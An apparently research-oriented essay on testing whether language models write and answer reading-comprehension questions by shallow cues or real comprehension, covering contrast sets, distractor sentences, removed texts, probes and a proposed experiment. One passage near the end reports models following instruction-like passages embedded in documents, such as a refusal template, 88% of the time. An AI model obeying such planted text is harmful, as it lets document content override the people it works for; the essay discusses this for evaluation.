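The particular wrong answer can also be informative. A model that picks the only name in the text would probably answer "Vera Holt" rather than "The text doesn't say". If a model would answer "Vera Holt" with probability 0.5 when using shallow cues and 0.1 when it comprehends the text, that answer alone would raise the probability of shallow cues from 50% to 83%. Even this would mostly be evidence about how the model answered. To find out how it formed the question, an evaluator would have to check whether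 its questions change when the meaning of the text does.

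## Tests that tell shallow cues from comprehension

Most relevant published experiments score a model's answers to questions. They can detect when a model uses shallow cues to answer. But Šindelář and Bojar's claim is about how models write questions, and far fewer experiments have tested that.

### The model's own questions and other people's

One test extends the round trip by having the model under test, a second model and a person all write questions about the same texts. The model under test then answers every question without being told who wrote it. If it gets its own questions wrong more often than the others, something about its questions needs explaining. The sets must be equally hard, so people should answer the questions too, and the evaluator should compare only questions that similar shares of people got right.

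Neither hypothesis firmly predicts the error rates, because a model that wrote a question from shallow cues could still read the text properly when answering it. Writing from shallow cues should mainly produce more unanswerable questions, which the evaluator has to count separately.

A model may also answer wrongly because the question is flawed. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Evaluating Automatically Generated Questions*, Dittel, Clark and colleagues (2024) used wrong answers to find bad questions. They work for VitalSource, whose software adds practice questions to digital textbooks. GPT-4 answered 54 fill-in-the-blank questions that a program without a language model had made from a chemistry textbook. It got 43 right (79.6%), while students got 41.2% right on their first attempts.

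VitalSource rejects a question if students score too low on it or if more than one of the first 100 marks it as unhelpful. Those rules would reject 27 of the 54 questions. Eight of the 11 questions that GPT-4 got wrong were among the 27, so a wrong answer predicted rejection with 73% precision, but those eight were only 30% of the rejected questions. Half of all the questions failed the rules, so 73% is a modest improvement on chance, and a question that students find hard isn't necessarily bad. When GPT-4 also had the surrounding paragraph, it got eight questions wrong, and six of those were among the 27.

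For one question, GPT-4 had to fill in the missing word in "The order of a(n) ______ bond is a guide to its strength". It wrote "chemical", but the textbook has "covalent". Both words fit the sentence, so this mistake is not evidence that GPT-4 misunderstood any chemistry.

Developers also check whether a question and its answer agree. During training, the 2022 system by Wang and colleagues writes a question for a chosen answer, then answers that question from the passage to see whether the two answers match. *CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) starts with the question instead. A small model solves a problem five times, and if no answer gets a majority, a second model turns each solution back into a question. The method then picks the solution whose question is most like the original. On grade-school mathematics, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 35.8% with plain voting to 39.2%, but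 most gains across the models and benchmarks were under two points. Kim and Yoon trained the second model because the small models wrote questions badly, so writing a question isn't always easier than answering one.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) goes further and, like R-Zero, trains a model on its own majority answers. All these methods assume that answers agree because they are right, or at least because they come from the same content.

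### Taking the text away

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, found that models agree more often than chance on answers to questions about things that don't exist. They had 13 models from 2023 and 2024 write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and mark one of four options as correct. They then gave the models one another's questions and their own, with the options shuffled. When the models answered, they chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

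In a second version, the question writer first invented a paragraph explaining the concept and then wrote a question about it. The models that answered never saw the paragraph, yet they chose the marked option 86% of the time.

The researchers themselves guessed at 340 of the questions and got 35% of the first kind and 55% of the second right. One visible clue was length, since for most of the question writers the marked option was the longest in over half of the questions based on a paragraph. But always choosing the longest option would not reach 86%, nor would choosing the option to which a model gave the highest probability as a continuation. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that the models trained on similar data and so invent things in similar ways. Older models such as GPT-2 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX did little better than chance.

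So a model can reproduce its reference answer without the text or any knowledge of the subject. An evaluator can measure how much the text contributes by asking each question with and without it. In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, Säuberli and Clematide (2024) call the difference in accuracy "text informativity". They used simplified German news articles, with multiple-choice questions written by people, Llama 2 and GPT-4. People and both models judged whether each option was true, so guessing would be right half the time.

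| Questions by | Gain from the text: people | Gain from the text: Llama 2 | Gain from the text: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Having the text raised GPT-4's accuracy by 23 percentage points on its own questions and by 27 on the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A low gain can mean that a question was easy to guess or that it was hard even with the text. GPT-4's questions were the most answerable of the three sets, but they were also easy to guess, often because they asked about widely known events. People more often asked what the text said about something, which is harder to guess.

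Säuberli and Clematide also found wrong answer keys, mostly from Llama 2, which sometimes marked an option as true when none was right.

A model should be unable to answer the mill question without the text, because Vera Holt is made up. If accuracy falls when the text is removed, the model was using the text, but it may have just picked the only name in the passage. The test can therefore rule out general knowledge and clues in the options as explanations, but not word matching.

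The evaluator should also remove the text completely instead of replacing it with an unrelated one. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that giving a small model called nanochat a document without the answer lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points on one dataset and 1.5 on another, compared with giving it no document.

### Reversing the meaning and keeping the words

A better test against word matching is to change what the passage means while keeping nearly all its words:

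> Vera Holt sold the mill to her brother in 1911. She had run it for nine years and sold it to pay a debt.

"Who ran the mill before 1911?" is still a good question, but the answer is now Vera Holt. The evaluator asks it about each passage in a separate prompt and counts a pair as right only if both answers are right.

| How the model answers | Original (her brother) | Reversed (Vera Holt) | Answers right | Pairs right |
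|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Vera Holt" | Wrong | Right | 50% | 0% |
| Always "her brother" | Right | Wrong | 50% | 0% |
| Picks one of the two at random | Right half the time | Right half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Understands both passages | Right | Right | 100% | 100% |

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made this method well known in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts took questions from ten existing datasets and made small changes that usually changed the right answer. For example, one sentence said an astronaut's career "followed a normal progression once she was picked" by NASA, and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. Performance fell by up to 25% on the changed examples, and by more when models had to get every version right. Those models are long out of date, but the rule that every version must be right is still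 in use. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), which tests whether models can detect misogyny in mixed Hindi and English, points out that a model that gets half of every pair right has 50% accuracy but no consistent pairs.

Gardner and colleagues warn that such a test can show that a model fails to follow the meaning but can't show that it succeeds. The mill passages are a good example. The original has "He had run it" and the reversed version has "She had run it", so a model could get both right by matching the pronoun to the person of that sex, without understanding who bought and who sold. A fairer pair would remove that clue:

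> Vera Holt bought the mill from her sister in 1911. The seller had run it for nine years.

> Vera Holt sold the mill to her sister in 1911. The seller had run it for nine years.

Some newer datasets make an easier change. *Accept or Repair* (2026) studies how to get models to follow a passage that conflicts with what they learned in training. It uses NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. In the mill passage, this might turn the brother into a cousin. A model that relied on its memory of a real mill would fail, but one that matched words would still pass, because the cousin appears exactly where the brother did.

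Using a model to check that each edited passage really changes the answer can bias the test. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) concerns pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. Three models voted on 2,041 pairs that people had already judged, and this validation made the benchmark easier for language models. Similarly, a model that misreads an edited passage may reject a valid edit, and the test then loses the cases that models find hard.

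### Adding a misleading sentence

The opposite approach leaves the right answer alone and adds a sentence that looks relevant. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this automatically. On the mill question, their method would go roughly like this:

1. Change some details of the question, for example to "Who ran the bakery before 1912?"
2. Make up an answer of the right type, such as "Ada Pell".
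3. Combine them into a statement, "Ada Pell ran the bakery before 1912", and have people correct the grammar.
4. Add the statement to the end of the passage.

Someone who understands the passage will ignore Ada Pell, while a model that looks for the sentence most like the question may choose her. The average score of 16 models on SQuAD fell from 75 to 36 (F1, out of 100), partly because the program could pick the sentence that lowered each model's score the most. With one added sentence chosen at random, the scores of four of the models fell from about 76 to 43, and people's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

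A model can learn to pass this test without understanding any better. If the added sentence always comes last, training on such examples teaches the model to ignore the last sentence. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore varies the sentence's position and the made-up answers.

Recent versions of the test use whole documents as distractions. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, its accuracy was 87% when all the distracting documents were easy to dismiss, 72.5% when a tenth of them were hard, and 62% when all of them were. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell only from 89% with all easy documents to 82.5% with all hard ones.

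*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a steeper fall. A model had to retrieve an item from among 50 distractors. It succeeded in all 15 trials when no distractor closely resembled the correct item, but in only 10 when one did and 5 when two did. The drop is large, although 15 trials is a very small sample.

In inputs this long, a model may fail because it can't find the right passage, even if it would understand that passage on its own. People get distracted too, and *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on psychological research in which interesting but irrelevant details made people remember less of a text's main ideas. A model can therefore lose a little accuracy and still comprehend the text. A wrong answer of "Ada Pell" would be more informative than the loss of accuracy alone.

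### Testing the question writer directly

In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose what to ask about when they turn documents into training data. In one experiment, they put a banner reading "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above a short, unremarkable paragraph from a research paper. The share of generated questions about that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although its content was the same.

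This is a shallow cue by the definition used here, but following it is fairly reasonable. A teacher would also pay more attention to a paragraph with that label.

The results of another of their experiments are harder to excuse. They inserted, at regular points in the documents, a fragment of HTML-like junk of the kind left when a program converts a web page to text badly. For several of the prompts and models, 77% to 94% of the output on one collection was about the junk, and the figures on the other two reached 55% to 88%. The six models had 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones were also affected.

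So a text's appearance can strongly influence the topics these models write questions about, which supports part of what Šindelář and Bojar suspected. But this influence doesn't show that the models wrote the questions without processing the text's meaning. The junk contained names and figures, so a model could have understood the junk and written a question that the junk answered, even if the topic was silly.

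To test the wording of the question, an evaluator could give the writer the two passages about Vera Holt and her sister and ask each time for a question beginning "How long did". Only one person's time at the mill is known in each passage:

| Passage | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Holt bought the mill from her sister | How long did her sister run the mill? | How long did Vera Holt run the mill? |
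| Vera Holt sold the mill to her sister | How long did Vera Holt run the mill? | How long did her sister run the mill? |

A writer that understands the passages will ask about a different person for each one. One that combines the most prominent name with words from the text will ask about Vera Holt both times, so it will get half of the questions right but never both in a pair. All four questions are well-formed and share about the same number of words with the text, so neither fluency nor word overlap could separate the good ones from the bad.

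Nobody seems to have published this experiment, although it is easy to run and tests Šindelář and Bojar's claim more directly than collecting wrong reference answers does. Its main weakness is that the prompt sets part of the question, so a model that passes might still use shallow cues when it can ask anything.

### Mismatched and garbled input

The organisers of the 2025 task considered the tests with deliberately damaged input their most reliable. For the Students, they paired texts with unrelated questions. In the case described earlier, the question was about insulin and the text was about a party's election committee. GPT-4.1-nano detected the mismatch, and Llama-3-8b answered from general knowledge. The third Student, from LLMinds, answered with a fact from the text that had nothing to do with insulin, namely that the election committee approves the strategy and financing of the campaign.

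Gemma-3-27b, one of the Evaluator systems, scored these answers 100, 95 and 0. The 95 is a serious mistake, because the Evaluator had the text, which contained none of the explanation.

The organisers also tested the Evaluators by shuffling the words of answers, supplying the wrong source text, altering the questions, and swapping in answers to other questions. A system that compared the meaning of the answer with the question and text should have scored most of these cases close to 0. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

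| Evaluator | Undamaged | Shuffled answer or wrong text | Altered question or swapped answer (two tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 83 | 33 | 59 and 67 |
| Mistral-7b | 62 | 55 | 58 and 59 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66 | 13 | 26 and 49 |

The last column combines two tests because the organisers' captions and discussion disagree about which is which. Mistral detected hardly any of the damage. Its scores vary so widely that nearly all must have been 0 or 100, so an average of 55 means it gave full marks to about half of the damaged items.

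The Evaluators also agreed with each other less about some of the damaged items, and the organisers suggest using such disagreement as a warning sign. Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano put 90% of the expert answers in the same third of the scale, but only 65% of the swapped ones. They still agreed on 85% when the words of the question were in random order. That may be reasonable, because most people could work out what "1911 mill ran who the before" means, and a Student that worked it out deserved a good score.

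An evaluator can also give a bad answer a low score without understanding it. In an example from the description of the Gemma system in *ELOQUENT Sensemaking Task* (Lutsai, Thér and colleagues, 2025), the question is about trade in the Roman Empire and the answer is about treating dehydration in hospitals. The Evaluator gave the answer 10 points and rightly called it unrelated. But it wrongly described the answer as "the full text of a chapter on the Roman Empire" and called 10 the lowest possible score, though the scale went down to 0.

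The organisers made damaged inputs only for Students and Evaluators, but they would work for testing Teachers too. If a passage's words are shuffled, a Teacher that relies on names, dates and stock phrases could still write fluent questions, while one that processes the meaning should object or ask only about what is still clear. A model might write questions anyway because it was instructed to, so the prompt should allow it to reply that the text makes no sense.

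A text that isn't garbled can still spoil a model's answers if it contains passages that look like instructions. Alimaskina and colleagues found that models answering questions about a document often follow such passages, for example a template for refusing to answer. Removing the passages first cut the average rate at which models followed them from 88% to 13%. An evaluator should also remove them before treating a poor answer as a sign of poor reading.

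### Swapping the order and asking for the supporting sentence

An evaluator can have the same model write some questions by picking the answer first and others by writing the question first, then compare how many reference answers are wrong in each set. Shallow methods tend to get reference answers right only when they pick the answer first, so the order should matter less if the model understands the text.

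The model might ask about easy parts of the text when it writes the question first and hard parts when it writes the answer first, or the reverse, so the evaluator should choose the sentence that each question must be about. Alimaskina and colleagues found that this also makes the question writer less likely to keep returning to whatever stands out most. The evaluator also needs to turn off any reasoning before the output, because the model could otherwise settle on an answer before it writes the question. Even then, a moderate difference between the two orders would not prove much, because answer-first generation saves the model a step, which should help it whether or not it understands the text.

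The evaluator can also ask the model to copy the sentences that support its answer. To answer "Who ran the mill before 1911?", the model needs both sentences of the original passage. If it answers "her brother" and copies both, that is mild evidence that it connected them. If it answers "Vera Holt" and copies only the first, it probably didn't connect them.

A model can find a sentence that supports its answer after choosing the answer some other way, and its own account of where the answer came from is hard to check. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), models answered a question with a document in the prompt. The researchers then removed the document from the model's stored internal state or replaced it with an irrelevant fact, leaving the question and answer in place, and asked the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. In the main experiment, removing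 or replacing the document never changed a model's report.

These reports may well have been accurate, because the models had the document when they answered. But the result shows that a model doesn't produce such a report by checking the document. A better way to test whether the model relied on the sentence it cited is to delete that sentence and ask the question again in a new prompt. If the model still answers "her brother", it either didn't need the sentence or guessed.

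### Looking inside the model

A model may represent the right answer internally and still give a wrong one. *Shared Imagination* provides some behavioural evidence of this. When Zhou and colleagues asked models directly whether an invented paragraph described a real concept, the models often answered correctly that it didn't. When the models had to answer a question based on such a paragraph without seeing the paragraph, they were much less likely to choose an option saying that the concept didn't exist. The comparison is imperfect because the paragraph may have contained clues, but it suggests that models that can identify a concept as invented don't always use that ability when answering questions about it.

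For models with public weights, researchers can look for the unused knowledge directly. They could record a model's activations as it reads hundreds of passages like the one about the mill, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those activations who ran the business first. They would then test the probe on passages where the model answered wrongly. If the probe predicts "brother" when the model writes "Vera Holt", the model had the information and something else determined its answer. If the probe does no better than chance, the model may never have inferred who came first, or the probe may have used the wrong activations.

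A probe can itself rely on shallow cues, such as which words are in the passage. Pairs of sentences that use the same words in different roles help prevent this, because a probe that detected only the words would get no more than half of the sentences right. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" as controls when comparing Llama-3.2-3B's internal states.

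The experiments on rhyming couplets showed that a model doesn't necessarily use information that can be read from its activations. Researchers would therefore have to alter the part of the internal state that represents who ran the mill and see what changes.

The same method could show whether writing and answering rely on the same information. Suppose researchers make the model represent the sister as the buyer instead of the seller. If it then answers "Vera Holt" and also writes a question about how long Vera Holt ran the mill, both tasks use that representation. If only the answer changes, the model wrote the question without using that representation, perhaps from shallow cues. Researchers do not seem to have published this comparison for question writing, and outsiders can't run it on models whose weights are secret.

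### What the explanations predict

The table includes the possibility, raised earlier, that the model used a cue only when it answered.

| Test | Cues used to write the question | Cues used only to answer it | Comprehension in both, with occasional slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own and other people's questions | More unanswerable questions among the model's own | Many wrong answers, whoever wrote the question | Few wrong answers on any set |
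| Text removed (invented passages) | Some stock questions that need no text | Accuracy may stay high if the options contain clues | Accuracy falls to guessing |
| Meaning reversed before answering | No firm prediction | The answer often stays the same | The answer changes |
| Meaning reversed before writing | "How long did" questions keep the same name | The name changes | The name changes |
| Misleading sentence added before answering | No firm prediction | The model often picks the decoy | A small loss of accuracy |
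| Junk added before writing | Many questions about the junk | Few questions about the junk | Few questions about the junk |
| Question first instead of answer first | Many more wrong reference answers | Many more wrong reference answers | Slightly more wrong reference answers |
| Probe and altered internal state | The question doesn't depend on who ran the mill | The right answer is present but unused | Both outputs depend on who ran the mill |

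Only the tests that change what the writer receives, and the internal one, clearly separate the first explanation from the second.

### A combined experiment

One experiment could include most of these tests:

1. People write 250 pairs of short passages with invented names, like the two about Vera Holt and her sister. Three other people check that the meaning really reverses, and no model takes part in the checking.
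2. Using one passage from each pair, the model under test writes one question answer-first and another question-first, both about a sentence chosen in advance. A second model and a person each write a question about the same sentence. This gives 1,000 questions.
3. Two people who don't know who wrote each question judge whether it is answerable and whether its reference answer is right.
4. The model under test answers every question in a few words, in separate prompts, with the original passage, with the reversed passage and with no passage. This gives 3,000 answers. Questions that have the same answer in both passages serve as a check that the model doesn't change its answers for no reason.
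5. The model also writes a "How long did" question, or a similar one that suits the topic, for each of the 500 passages.

If 80% of the questions are answerable, each source will provide about 200 answerable questions. That is enough to detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 20% about four times in five, at the 5% significance level. For the paired questions in the last step, a writer that picked one of the two people at random would get 25% of the pairs right. With 250 pairs, the margin of error around that figure is about five percentage points, so the test should detect even a weak ability to follow the meaning.

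The strongest current models may make too few mistakes on passages this short to reveal a difference in error rates. Telling an error rate of 1% from one of 2% would take about 2,300 answerable questions from each source. Making the passages harder, with more people and more changes of ownership, would take less work. A pilot with 30 pairs would show whether harder passages are necessary.
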